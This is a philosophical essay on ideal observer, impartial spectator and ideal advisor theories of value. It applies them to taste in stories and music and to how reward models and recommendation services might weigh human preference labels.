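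In partial defense, Taliaferro argues that it would be peculiar to condemn an act while believing that you would approve of it if you were impartial, knew more of the facts and understood how everyone involved felt. It would be about as peculiar to insist that ending B is better while believing that you would prefer ending A if you had noticed everything in both. This gives us a reason to care what a better-placed version of ourselves would think, but it doesn't show that this version should be omniscient.

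Ben-Moshe's alternative comes from Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. In Smith's account, we judge other people and notice that they judge us, and so learn to see ourselves through their eyes. We then discover that some of them have the facts wrong or have a personal stake. Because we want to deserve approval as well as receive it, we imagine an impartial spectator who knows enough about the situation and has no particular connection with anyone in it.

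In one of Ben-Moshe's examples, a mother praises her son for a drawing that his brother made. The boy comes to find the praise unsatisfying because she is wrong about who drew it. Later he may discount her praise even for his own drawings, because she is his mother, and look for a judge with no stake in them.

An impartial spectator of this kind could still share a whole society's prejudices. A slaveholder, for example, might be scrupulously fair to other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second stage, in which people learn about those their society disregards, imagine being in their position, and gradually form the idea of a universal spectator who takes everyone into account. He cites John Newton, a slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist and wrote about what he had seen. The universal spectator still allows for local virtues. Smith remarked that manners Russians would admire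 might seem rude at the French court, and Ben-Moshe can accept both codes of politeness while rejecting any custom that permits slavery.

Ben-Moshe defends this account against three challenges:

- **Motivation.** Nick Zangwill objects that people often do something because it is right, and not to win approval. Ben-Moshe replies that they want to be *worthy* of approval, and that the impartial spectator determines who is.
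- **Ad hoc idealization.** David Enoch charges that theories like this have no good reason to idealize. Ben-Moshe answers that we already correct for ignorance and bias when we justify moral judgments. Our approval sets the standard from the start, he argues, so our corrected approval can set the corrected standard.
- **A standard for the standard.** Building on Sayre-McCord's work, Ben-Moshe asks how we could check the spectator itself. If the spectator does the checking, it passes trivially. If another judge does it, we need to know why that judge isn't the standard. Ben-Moshe's answer is that actual people should ask whether they can recognize their own best selves in the spectator, which he thinks they can't do with Firth's observer.

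Smith's spectator solves some of the problems with taste. It can discount the mother's praise, and since it isn't omniscient, it can read a detective story without knowing the ending. But the universal spectator condemns slavery because it gives the slave's interests the same weight as the slaveholder's, and comparing two endings doesn't usually involve weighing one person's interests against another's. If we gave equal weight to every reader's response instead, we would again be judging by majority vote.

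### What a reward model would have to predict

A reward model built to Firth's standard would have to predict which ending any ideal observer would prefer, and whether all of them would prefer the same one. Its scores would also need a new interpretation. In the example of the thousand readers, a score gap of 0.85 meant that 70% of them preferred B. When ideal observers agree, all of them prefer the same ending, and no finite gap can represent that, because the gap for a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1. A gap of 0.85 could still express the model's uncertainty, as a 70% chance that all the observers would choose B.

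No ideal observer has ever rated a story, so no set of labels contains their verdict. Every human label comes from someone who knew only some of the facts and brought a particular temperament to the text. Developers could treat labels as evidence, much as Kawall treats Dorothy Day's commitments, and give more weight to readers who had studied both endings closely without knowing who wrote them. But they couldn't use pairwise accuracy on ordinary labels to decide how much more weight to give. If most readers were wrong about ending B and the model correctly preferred A, the test would count the model's answer as an error.

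## The ideal advisor: what an informed version of you would want for you

Suppose every ideal observer would prefer ending A, in which two sisters stay estranged. A woman choosing a story for tonight, who quarreled with her own sister last week, could accept that A is the better ending and still ask which ending would be better for her.

Her ideal advisor, an improved version of herself, is meant to answer that question. Unlike Firth's observers, advisors to different people don't have to agree, so their recommendations can't settle an argument about which ending is better as a piece of writing.

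The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Recent debate has centered on Peter Railton's 1986 version and on objections to theories of this kind from David Sobel, Connie Rosati and J. David Velleman.

### Why the advisor doesn't choose for itself

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) retraces the steps that led to Railton's theory. The simplest view is that something is good for me if I desire it. But I may desire a drug without knowing its long-term effects, so we should ask what I would desire if I knew them. I would also have to be able to understand the facts and reason from them, and to know what each option would be like for me, which someone choosing between two films can't learn from plot summaries. Adding these conditions gives us a full-information account, on which a person's good is what that person would want if fully and vividly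 informed.

But this informed person may no longer have much in common with the actual one. Shemmer imagines a laborer with little schooling whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. The informed self wants to spend the evening on a hard problem, but that doesn't show that the laborer should.

Railton's solution was to add a second level. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, calls the actual person A and the improved one A+. In that notation:

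x is good for A exactly when A+ would want A to want x

Suppose Ana has just started listening to classical music and likes Strauss waltzes. Ana+, the informed version of her, knows the whole repertoire and finds the waltzes dull. For herself, Ana+ would choose a Bartók quartet. But she knows that Ana would hear only scraping and might give up on classical music altogether, so she may want Ana to want the waltzes for now and perhaps some Haydn next month.

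The second level also helps with detective stories, which were a problem for Firth's omniscient observer. Ana+ already knows who the murderer is, so she has no reason to read the book herself, but she can still want Ana to read it, and to do so before seeing any reviews.

To make such adjustments, though, Ana+ has to wish Ana well, and Shemmer points out that nothing in the theory guarantees this. A man may want his neighbor to clean their shared path more often simply because that would suit him. Stipulating that the advisor is benevolent makes the theory circular, because a benevolent advisor wants what is good for the person, which is what the theory was trying to define. Shemmer finds the same circularity in a case about wine. An advisor with a refined palate might advise against an expensive bottle because the actual drinker wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. This is sensible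 advice, but it already relies on an idea of what benefits the drinker.

The circle matters less when choosing music than when choosing how to live. If Ana asks for something she will enjoy this evening, she has already said what would count as a good recommendation. People rarely give such clear instructions about their lives.

Another of Shemmer's arguments is more troublesome for taste. Suppose someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and her informed self has tried vanilla and loves it. Shemmer argues that the informed self can't justify recommending vanilla unless it serves something the actual person already wants. Saying that everyone wants pleasure doesn't help, because part of a desire theory's appeal was that it would explain pleasure in terms of desire. Career advice can usually appeal to aims a person already has, but much advice about taste amounts to "try it, you'll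 like it." Still, this is mainly a problem for defining someone's good. A friend can recommend vanilla without a theory of pleasure, as long as the other person wants ice cream she will like.

### Too many voices

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel raised four objections to the approach and concluded that it was unworkable. He began with the fact that people's outlooks change over time, so giving someone full information at twenty and again at fifty might not produce the same advisor. Hume's reader might still have loved Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty if he had been fully informed all along. Letting the advisor from one age choose his books seems arbitrary. Combining the advisors means deciding how much each counts, and it would take an argument to show that they all agree.

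Preferences can also depend on the choice itself. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. Similarly, a music student choosing between the violin and the piano might come to envy players of whichever instrument she turned down. Her two possible later selves would then give her opposite advice.

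Most judgments of taste escape this objection fairly easily, because a person can read Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. Sobel later defended the view that things have value because we value them. In *From Valuing to Value*, a review of Sobel's 2016 book of the same name, Bramble reports a suggestion that would help here. We might count only what a person wants at a given time *for* that time. This was meant to stop an abandoned childhood wish to drive a fire truck from giving an adult a reason to drive one. It would also let the informed twenty-year-old choose what to read at twenty. A whole life is harder to divide up, since a career chosen at twenty uses up years that belong to the fifty-year-old. The same is true of some matters of taste, such as a tattoo, which has to please its owner for decades.

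### Hearing everything for the first time

Sobel's next two objections depend on the claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

The slow movement of Haydn's "Surprise" Symphony begins softly and then startles the audience with a loud chord. Ana+ needs to know what this would be like for Ana, who has never heard it. But Ana+ has heard the symphony many times, along with a good deal of heavy metal, so the chord no longer strikes her as surprising or even very loud. In Campbell's example, every life that an advisor might sample includes 1963, so the news of President Kennedy's assassination would properly shock her only the first time.

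One solution is for the advisor to live each life with amnesia about the others, then regain all the memories at the end. Campbell compares this to waking from a series of dreams, each of which seemed real while it lasted.

Sobel objected that the advisor who wakes up might be a poor judge of what she remembers. She now sees each life from the standpoint of someone who has lived them all, which may be very different from how it seemed at the time. Ana+ may recall being thrilled by Haydn's chord much as an adult who knows how a magic trick works recalls being thrilled by it at six. It isn't obvious whether she should trust her earlier reaction or her present one.

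He also worried that the procedure might drive the advisor insane. In music, the equivalent would be an advisor who regained, all at once, the memory of every concert she could have attended, in every state of mind. We could require her to stay sane, but a mind that can absorb thousands of lives and remain calm may be too unlike Ana's to set a standard for her.

Both objections are weaker for a single piece of music, since Ana+ has to forget only one symphony rather than a whole life. People who reread a detective story after ten years have often forgotten who the murderer was, without any special procedure. The objections regain some of their strength for tastes that take years to acquire. To compare what one devoted listener gets from Indian ragas with what another gets from Wagner, an advisor might have to live through two separate upbringings, one with each kind of music.

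Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more. He questions whether living a life is always the best way to judge it. If he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, and he doesn't want an idealized version of himself to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. He would prefer an advisor who judges possible experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about his future selves. This works well for heroin but less well for a taste for Wagner, because a beginner's current values may give her no reason to acquire it, even if she would later be very glad to have it.

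### Comparing two at a time

Perhaps the advisor doesn't need to hold every experience in mind at once. Campbell describes an advisor who compares possible lives in pairs, as often as she likes, to see which felt better. A life gets two points for each win, one for each comparison that is too close to call, and none for a loss.

The same method would work for recordings. Suppose Ana+ can't choose between recordings X and Y, or between Y and Z, but clearly enjoys X more than Z. X gets 1 + 2 = 3 points, Y gets 1 + 1 = 2, and Z gets 0 + 1 = 1. The scores rank X above Y and Y above Z even though Ana+ couldn't choose between the recordings in either pair, so the ranking is a best guess.

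Campbell's advisor ranks experiences only by how satisfying they felt from the inside. Campbell stresses that this ranking may differ from what the advisor would recommend, since the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's. Someone choosing a record for the evening has less reason to separate what would be most satisfying from what the advisor would recommend.

According to Bramble, Sobel now thinks pairwise comparison might answer his own objection. Sobel has also considered dropping comparisons and asking how far a life satisfies the preferences of the person living it, which might give a figure such as 74 percent. Bramble doubts either method would work. He doesn't believe pairwise comparisons could produce a reasonably detailed ranking of lives, and he thinks a person's satisfaction with her life carries little authority if she knows hardly anything about the alternatives.

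Stories and recordings are easier to compare than lives. People often compare them in pairs, and the labels used to train reward models often take this form. The first item can still affect the response to the second, but an experimenter can vary the order from person to person, which nobody can do with lives. Bramble's second worry still applies to art, because a listener who is 74 percent satisfied with her waltzes may never have heard anything else.

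### Looking down on the beginner

Sobel's last objection is that the informed self might think the actual person would be better off dead. She has known every pleasure and understood everything, so she might see the actual person's life as we would see our own after an accident that left us with severe brain damage. Her verdict would reflect how much she would lose by living that life, rather than how good or bad it is for the person living it.

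In music, the corresponding advice would be that Ana shouldn't bother listening. Ana+, her informed self, hears every inner voice of a fugue, while Ana follows the tune and loses her place. If Ana+ imagines having to listen as Ana does for the rest of her life, she may think silence would be better, even though Ana enjoys the music.

Yudkowsky traces the error to a known human tendency to feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as a gain of the same size. Suppose silence is worth 0, Ana's waltz is worth 20 to her, and Ana+ is used to 100. Ana+ experiences the waltz as a loss of 80, which she feels as strongly as a gain of at least 160. But for Ana, whose alternative is silence, the waltz is a gain of 20. Yudkowsky suggests building an advisor that evaluates outcomes directly, not as losses from its own position, and giving it an accurate model of how the actual person would react. It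 would then know that Ana would experience modest improvements as large, joyful gains.

This seems a good answer to the objection as it applies to music, and much of it also applies to lives. The objection is far less serious for taste, where the worst outcome is that someone misses music they would have enjoyed, but it is also more realistic. Far more people have met a connoisseur who thinks beginners are wasting their time than have met someone who regards ordinary human life as worthless.

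### Advice from a stranger

Rosati's objections concern the advisor's identity. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that for Rosati, a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An advisor may need emotional capacities that the actual person lacks, and may come to care about different things as a result. The actual person might then not care about what the advisor wants for her. For example, a woman who hates chocolate doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary version of her who is obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

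Ana might love dance music for the crowd and the physical energy. Ana+, who has studied scores for longer than Ana has been alive, might care mostly about counterpoint and want Ana to care about it too. Ana could reasonably say that Ana+ is a different person. The difficulty is clearer in Shemmer's example of a religious conversion, where an informed self converts, although the information permitted this without requiring it, and wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person has no new fact that would make it reasonable to follow. Similarly, Ana+ may have come to love counterpoint without learning anything that would make it reasonable for Ana to do the same.

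Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the ideal advisor theory. Rosati objected that the theory ties people to their current motives and so can't help them decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that people's ideals for themselves are among their motives, so the theory can idealize those too. If Ana wishes she were a more patient listener, Ana+ starts from that wish. Beaulieu also argues that the changes that come with becoming fully informed are improvements. This is easier to accept when a change corrects a mistake than when it replaces one love with another.

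Rosati herself wasn't sure how much the objection proved. According to Shemmer, she conceded that an informed self could have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, provided it addressed the concerns that made us want better information. Ana's concern may just be that she is missing something. If so, she has some reason to listen to a version of herself who has heard more, even one with odd priorities.

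The objection is usually weaker for taste than for choices about a whole life, because Ana can play the recommended record and see whether she likes it, but she can't try out a whole life in an evening. The objection is stronger when a taste is part of who someone is. For example, a punk who learns that her informed self prefers string quartets may conclude that the idealization went wrong.

In a second argument, Rosati questions whether a fully informed advisor is possible. Norlin explains it by comparing the choice of an ice cream with the choice of a life. Eating licorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change what a person likes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To fully appreciate both lives, an advisor would have to change so completely from one to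 the other that she might have no stable personality left with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows how hard such an advisor is to imagine, not that one is impossible.

Art falls between Norlin's two cases. One waltz barely changes Ana's taste, but a year of Bartók may change what she can stand to hear afterwards. So the argument has little force against an advisor who picks tonight's record, and more against one who plans a musical education.

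### How the facts are presented

Even if the advisor were sane, kind and recognizably Ana, we would still have to decide how to inform her. In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) criticized Richard Brandt's full-information account. He argued that the same facts can be represented in different ways, and that what a person ends up wanting may depend on which way we choose.

How Ana+ learns about Wagner may affect her attitude to him, even if she ends up with the same facts. She could read his antisemitic essays before hearing the prelude to *Tristan und Isolde*, or after. She could learn about the harmony from a score, or from a friend at a piano who keeps stopping to say "listen to this." Railton's requirement that the information be vivid doesn't settle how she should learn it, because there are many vivid ways of presenting it. Presenting the facts in every way doesn't help much,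 since they would still have to come in some order.

This objection is stronger for taste than for most life decisions. When someone is deciding whether to move to another city, the rent and the distance from her parents constrain the answer, however we present them. But a judgment of taste depends on how something strikes the judge, and presentation affects that. Giving the advisor the work itself partly solves the problem, since a recording or a poem already has a form and the advisor can listen to it or read it. We still have to decide how to present everything around the work, such as the composer's life and what other listeners thought.

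### Asking for less information

Several of these objections depend on the requirement that the advisor know everything. Norlin notes that Rosati might accept a theory that required only as much information as the person is capable of having. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends a moderate position of this kind. He places informed preferences between the preferences people actually have and the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. People can form informed preferences from accurate information and careful judgment, and he thinks satisfying these is what makes people better off. These preferences don't have to be perfectly consistent, and how much a person needs to know can vary with the choice and the person making it.

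This is attractive for judgments of taste. To choose between two recordings, Ana needs a quiet room, both recordings and perhaps a second hearing, but she doesn't need to have lived as a Viennese aristocrat. Her advisor is then so similar to the actual Ana that she might become that advisor by the end of the week, so the worries about amnesia, madness and strangers mostly disappear.

But somebody has to decide how much information is enough. Fumagalli reports that critics think this requires value judgments. Firth made his observer omniscient to avoid a similar problem. Most people would agree on what counts as a fair hearing of two recordings, but they would agree much less on what someone should know before choosing whether to have children. Even a fair hearing won't reveal that Ana would have preferred a third kind of music she has never heard.

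### Using the advisor to make an estimate

Railton's account is meant to define a person's good. A definition has to work in every case, so one advisor who goes mad or can't make up her mind counts against it. Someone who only wants to find out what would be good for Ana can use the imagined advisor to estimate it, and this method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Coherent extrapolated volition also uses idealized people to make estimates.

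Some of Sobel's objections then lose their force, depending on the method. One method adapts Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament. It simulates many versions of Ana, who start from different ages and develop along different paths, and seats some of them in a parliament where they vote and trade. A version who loves opera might give up her claim on most weeknights in return for one big production a year.

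The parliament provides a way to handle conflicting voices, and it doesn't need amnesia, because each member lives only one life. So it avoids the first three of Sobel's objections. It may not avoid the fourth, since members who have all risen far above Ana might look down on her.

The parliament has its own problems. No member has experienced every option, so the opera lover may underrate a life of jazz she never led. If most of the possible paths drove Ana insane, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be insane. Members might also pursue their own interests, for example by voting for whatever would make Ana more like themselves. And a simulation detailed enough to predict a person's reactions might be someone whose welfare matters.

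These problems are mostly smaller for taste. Predicting whether Ana will enjoy an opera after six months of listening is much easier than simulating her life. A music service could find real people who started out liking the same waltzes and later turned to opera or jazz, and ask them whether they were glad they did. Although these people are imperfect substitutes for Ana's possible selves, and those who gave up on opera may not bother to answer, they have all actually heard the music.

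### Choosing which advisor to trust

Suppose the parliament's members are all fully informed and consistent, and each would still give Ana different advice. Better information removes desires that rest on mistakes, such as wanting to be a concert pianist when you would hate practicing, but it also adds desires for things the person had never heard of, so it may not narrow down the options. Ana might love Javanese gamelan, medieval motets and free jazz, but not have time to become an expert in all three. There may be a different ideal Ana for each, and none of them has made an error.

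An ideal self doesn't seem to gain any special authority as an advisor by being the one most like the actual Ana, because the reason for idealizing was that her present tastes might rest on ignorance. Similarity is also hard to measure, since it isn't clear whether to go by how many of her present tastes survive or by how strong they were. Several ideal selves might also be equally close to her.

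With a suitable voting rule, a vote among the ideal selves would produce a decision. But the selves might support the winner for completely different reasons, and Ana could learn the result without feeling any pull toward it. That would be disappointing, because the theory's main attraction was that it tied a person's good to what she cares about.

The alternative, which its defender calls the trusteeship solution, is to let the actual person choose which ideal self to trust. On this view, if Ana would choose to be a particular ideal self once she knew about all of them, she should do what that self would want her to do. Like a trustee, that self uses its own judgment about her interests, even when this conflicts with her present preferences.

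Ana chooses only among candidates that have already been corrected, so she can't choose one whose plans depend on a false belief. This is the reply to the obvious objection that her choice gives the final say to the ignorant, inconsistent person whom idealization was supposed to correct. Ana also doesn't have to choose the familiar candidate. She might look over the possibilities and realize that free jazz was what she had been looking for all along.

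The reply is reasonable, but Ana still has to choose between life as a devotee of gamelan and life as a devotee of free jazz without the ear to appreciate either. The inexperience that led us to consult an advisor also affects her choice of advisor. This is a serious weakness when the choice concerns a whole life. It is milder for music, because she can choose one direction, listen for a few months and change her mind. By then she would be choosing from a slightly different list, since her new habits and the time she has already spent would be part of the person being idealized.

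People already make rough versions of this choice when they pick a teacher or copy the reading list of someone they admire. A recommendation model could help Ana make it by asking whether she wants to hear more of what she likes or learn to like something else, and which direction appeals to her. If its developers instead trained it to steer every beginner toward the quartets, they would be choosing her advisor for her.

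## Why an idealized verdict should bind anyone

Suppose a music service steers Ana from her waltzes toward string quartets because true judges prefer the quartets. She could accept that they do and still ask why their preference should matter to her, since she enjoys the waltzes and isn't a true judge.

The philosopher Jerrold Levinson raised this question in a 2002 paper, *Hume's Standard of Taste: The Real Problem*. Even if we could find every true judge, we would still have to explain why someone content with lesser works should care what those judges enjoy. The developers of the music service have to answer this too, and they would be following the verdict on somebody else's behalf.

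### Levinson's answer

Levinson calls true judges "ideal critics", and his answer runs roughly as follows:

1. Works that have passed the test of time are probably masterpieces, able to give unusually rewarding experiences.
2. Ideal critics are the people whose sensibilities let them appreciate masterpieces fully.
3. Someone who responds so well to masterpieces is probably good at detecting the same capacity in other works, including new ones.
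4. So if ideal critics prefer one work to another, it can probably give a more rewarding experience, and anyone who wants such experiences has a reason to learn to enjoy it.

On this account, the critics' liking works as a forecast. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, a blog post that follows Levinson, argues that we want a standard of taste to predict which works will please us most. This forecast binds Ana about as much as a weather report does. If she wants to stay dry, a prediction of rain gives her a reason to take an umbrella.

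John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, as Sobel presents it, is about one person. If someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, and not for moral reasons, that one is better for that person. Levinson's argument instead takes the preferences of people who know both quartets and waltzes and applies them to Ana, who knows only waltzes. It therefore depends on the empirical claim that she too would be better pleased if she trained her taste as they did.

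People who have learned to love quartets may well say they enjoy them more than waltzes, but a sample of them leaves out those who tried and gave up. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ana and 99 other waltz lovers get 6 points of enjoyment from an evening's listening. They spend a difficult year on quartets, averaging 4 points an evening. By the end, 40 of them love quartets and get 9 points an evening, while the other 60 go back to waltzes and 6 points. A survey of the 40 would show a gain of 3 points. A newcomer who can't tell which group she will join should expect a gain of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points an evening, and would need another twenty months to make up for the difficult year.

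That could still be a good bet for someone with decades of listening ahead. But the survey may be unreliable, because people suppress or exaggerate their responses to art, sometimes deceiving even themselves, and someone who has spent a year on Bartók has a motive to find it worthwhile. A better test would randomly assign newcomers to a year of guided listening or a year of listening to whatever they liked, then follow everyone, including those who quit.

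Even if the experiment favored Levinson, it would show only that Ana has a reason to develop her taste, not that she should hear a quartet tonight. Similarly, if ideal critics prefer the ending in which the two sisters stay estranged, a reader has some reason to learn to enjoy it. A developer who trained a model to give every reader that ending now would be skipping the learning.

### Would everyone end up with the same taste?

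If everyone successfully followed Levinson's advice, they would presumably all like the same things. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas calls this a nightmare. Levinson (2010), in *Artistic Worth and Personal Taste*, takes the worry seriously because he thinks that people's preferences in art partly make them who they are. He calls a person's preferences as a whole an "aesthetic personality". Since ideal critics share their preferences, they all seem to have the same aesthetic personality.

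In *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2013) finds fault with all three of Levinson's replies. One reply was that ideal critics reach perfection by different paths, and a critic who now loves only the best is still the person who once loved some particular lesser work. Riggle answers that this history makes her a distinct individual but not a distinct aesthetic personality. Levinson had defined an aesthetic personality as a set of preferences, and her history isn't one of her preferences, though it may have caused them.

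Levinson relied more on the reply that critics can agree several works are equally good and still prefer different ones. Riggle objects that such a preference may be only a passing mood, as when one critic feels like looking at a Warhol today and another at a Motherwell. If it is instead the kind of preference that sets the standard, ideal critics should share it. This is Riggle's least convincing criticism, because Hume described preferences that fall in between. A lifelong fondness for brevity over ornament is stable, but it doesn't settle which style is better. Riggle allows in a footnote that Levinson might borrow from Hume here, though Levinson would have to change his definition.

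The remaining reply was that critics with different memories will experience the same masterpieces differently. Riggle again objects that experiences aren't preferences. He also doubts that the experiences would differ much, since critics who agree about so many works in so many arts probably have similar reasons. And if the experiences did differ while every preference matched, nobody could tell.

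It isn't clear that sameness is so bad. In his later paper, Riggle observes that people are usually excited to meet someone who loves the same art. A world where many people only pretended to love the same things would be unpleasant, but he sees nothing obviously wrong with one where they all really did. Wanting to be different also seems an odd reason to choose between composers. If Ana learned that a friend with the same taste had taken up Schubert's piano sonatas, that would hardly be a good reason to take up Brahms's instead.

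Riggle adds that an ideal of taste can survive objections that have nothing to do with aesthetic value. Similarly, believing only truths could still be the ideal for knowledge even if someone may have a practical reason to believe a falsehood. But a developer has to consider practical reasons as well. If one model steered millions of people toward the same books, publishers might stop printing unusual ones, even if each reader enjoyed their reading more.

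Riggle's own objection to the ideal weakens Levinson's answer more. Finding something beautiful can make a person less interested in finding more beauty. The American painter Charles Burchfield wrote in 1914 that the nature around his home was all the beauty he wished for, and that he didn't envy the Italians their skies. Levinson's forecast gives a reason to people who want more rewarding experiences than they have, but Burchfield could have believed it and still been content with what he had at home.

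### Enoch's watch

Levinson can at least explain why he consults critics with better taste than his own, because he thinks they detect value that is already there. Someone who thinks preferences constitute value needs a different explanation. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argued that there was no good one, and Sobel sets out Enoch's argument before replying to it.

Enoch gives the example of a watch. If we want to know the time, it makes sense to charge the watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to charge the battery, because any reading would be correct.

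The subjectivist about well-being seems to be in this second situation. If ending B is better for a reader *because* she prefers it, her preference can't be a bad reading of anything, even if she skimmed. The subjectivist could accept that and rely on people's actual preferences. This fits the spirit of subjectivism but gives implausible verdicts, for example that a woman would benefit from marrying the high school sweetheart she longs for, even though the marriage would be miserable. Alternatively, the subjectivist could idealize the preferences. Enoch thinks this improves the verdicts, but that the only good reason to idealize is that there was a right answer all along, which a subjectivist denies.

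He considered four reasons that a subjectivist might give:

- **Idealizing makes preferences more reliable.** This is the reason for charging the watch, so it is available only to someone who thinks there is an independent fact to get right.
- **Idealized preferences give the right verdicts.** Enoch granted this for the sake of argument but wanted something more, because in principle we could construct any number of theories that give the same verdicts.
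- **We already idealize when we justify our choices.** The philosopher David Lewis had pointed out that when people are unsure whether something is good for them, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replied that they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that a clearer view helps them discover what is good.
- **Our ordinary idea of value is confused and needs revising.** A revised idea could keep the practice of idealizing and drop the assumption that there is something to discover.

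Enoch conceded that his objections do not refute the revisionary reason for idealizing. Sobel notes that this was a large concession, because many of the best-known idealizers, including Lewis, Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as revisions. Ben-Moshe's defense of the impartial spectator also starts from how people already justify their judgments.

The revision is easy to accept for ice cream, since hardly anyone thinks there is an independent fact about whether pistachio beats vanilla. It is harder to accept for novels, because a revisionist has to explain what people are arguing about if there is no independent value for them to get wrong.

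### The real option and the imagined one

Sobel thinks Enoch overlooked a better reason to idealize. A woman who longs to marry her sweetheart, but would be unhappy with him, wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. If accurate information would make a desire disappear, the desire was in a sense never for the real thing. Subjectivists base a person's good on what she wants, so accurate information about her options serves their own purpose.

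This is the point of Sobel's ice cream test, in which tasters cleanse their palates. The people running the test could do it double-blind, without knowing which flavor ought to win. Like the owner of the watch, they assume an independent fact, but it is a fact about what eating pistachio is like, not about how good pistachio is.

Sobel has another argument against the suspicion that idealizers rig their procedure to get the verdicts they want. Their critics complain that nobody could work out what a fully informed person would prefer. But someone trying to rig the results would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are that hard to know.

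Enoch had also argued that subjectivists should favor actual desires by default, since they aim to connect a person's good to the person as she is. Sobel replies that people aren't usually alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Travelers ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be very strange to refuse on the grounds that the resulting desires would feel foreign. Actual desires can be more alienating, because they include desires people wish they didn't have.

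One might object that the taster wanted a flavor she would enjoy all along, so the test only told her how to get it. Donald Hubin defends a similar view, on which her disappointment with a flavor is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use this objection, because Enoch thinks Hubin's view needs a justification just as much as idealization does. That reply works against Enoch but not against everyone. The dispute makes no difference to someone recommending ice cream, since the recommendation is the same either way. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained that Sobel hadn't solved the problem.

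Sobel's reply seems right to me only for some idealizations, namely those that show a person what an option is like.

 The table applies it to several changes that we might make to a reader of the two endings.

| Change to the reader | Does it show her what the endings are like? |
|---|---|
| She reads both to the last line | Yes. A skimmer is partly choosing between endings she has imagined |
| She reads them rested, and in both orders | Yes, for the same reason that the taster cleanses her palate |
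| She tries a kind of story she has never read | Yes, if one of the endings is of that kind |
| She stops favoring the ending a friend wrote | Only if the friendship made her misread it. If she sees exactly what is on the page and enjoys it more because it is his, she has made no mistake about it |
| She trains her ear for prose for five years | Not clearly. She learns what the endings are like for the reader she has become |

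So Sobel's reason supports information and exposure, but it doesn't by itself support impartiality or refinement. King helps explain why in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*. It may take training to notice that Coca-Cola tastes different from a can than from a bottle, but we can describe that skill without saying what is good. Delicacy, good sense and freedom from prejudice don't seem purely descriptive, because to say that a critic has good judgment is to evaluate how she judges.

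King calls a theory that includes such traits a normative ideal observer theory. Its advantage is that it allows many normal people, in normal conditions, to be wrong about what is beautiful. But it explains beauty in terms of fitting responses without explaining what makes a response fitting, so it doesn't explain why anyone should defer to a critic with good judgment.

A developer therefore doesn't need a view about what makes a story good to throw out the labels of readers who skimmed. Preferring an editor's label to a careful novice's does require either such a view or Levinson's bet that the novice would eventually be glad to have the editor's taste.

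### Choosing how to idealize

Some philosophers who find idealization attractive have come to doubt that it could give anyone a privileged standard. Their doubts begin with a difference between people and a simple robot whose goal is written in its memory. The robot's programmers can give it more information and check that the goal stays the same, but a person's values aren't written down anywhere. On the idealizing view, a person's values are whatever the right idealization would produce, so we can't choose the idealization by checking that it leaves them unchanged.

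A course in criticism might make nearly everyone who takes it stop enjoying happy endings, even though it teaches nothing false. Its graduates say it opened their eyes, while their friends say it spoiled their reading. Which ending is better for a reader could depend on whether her ideal self has taken the course, so we need some way to decide whether it has.

The facts about the world don't seem to settle which verdict counts as the idealized one. A reader could know everything about two possible endings to a story and still have to decide whether to trust her reaction on a calm evening or a tearful one, and how consistent her verdicts on different stories should be.

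We could instead use the idealization that the reader herself now favors, but she may be as undecided about courses in criticism as she is about endings. If she has a firm opinion, this method can't count it as mistaken, although she could easily be wrong about which kind of education would do her good. It also lets her opinions about how to improve her taste overrule her love of happy endings, and it isn't obvious why they should.

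Asking which idealization a person would favor after being idealized is circular, because we have to choose a way to idealize her before we can ask. Her approval of the process afterward isn't enough to justify it either, because the process may have produced that approval, just as thorough brainwashing might make someone approve of brainwashing.

Different routes may also lead to different ideal selves, as they did for Ana. The routes could converge if people heard and thought about enough, but nobody knows whether they would. A defender of idealization can accept much of this divergence, because Ana's possible ideal selves might disagree about jazz and Wagner but all reject a recording ruined by static. The standard would then rule out some choices without ranking the rest.

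Another worry is that this view makes the judge passive. Suppose Ana believes that the best music for her is whatever she would choose with full information, and one day she has full information. By her theory, she should choose whatever a fully informed Ana would choose, but she *is* the fully informed Ana, and she can't find the answer by predicting herself. At some point she has to choose without copying anyone's choice.

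The philosophers who raise these worries conclude that ideal selves are possible advisors whom a person may decide to trust. Ana can admire a version of herself who has heard everything, and take its advice most evenings. If a far more intelligent version told her that the finest music was a pattern of clicks whose appeal it couldn't explain to her, she could decline its advice. Even if every ideal version of her agreed, she would still decide how to respond.

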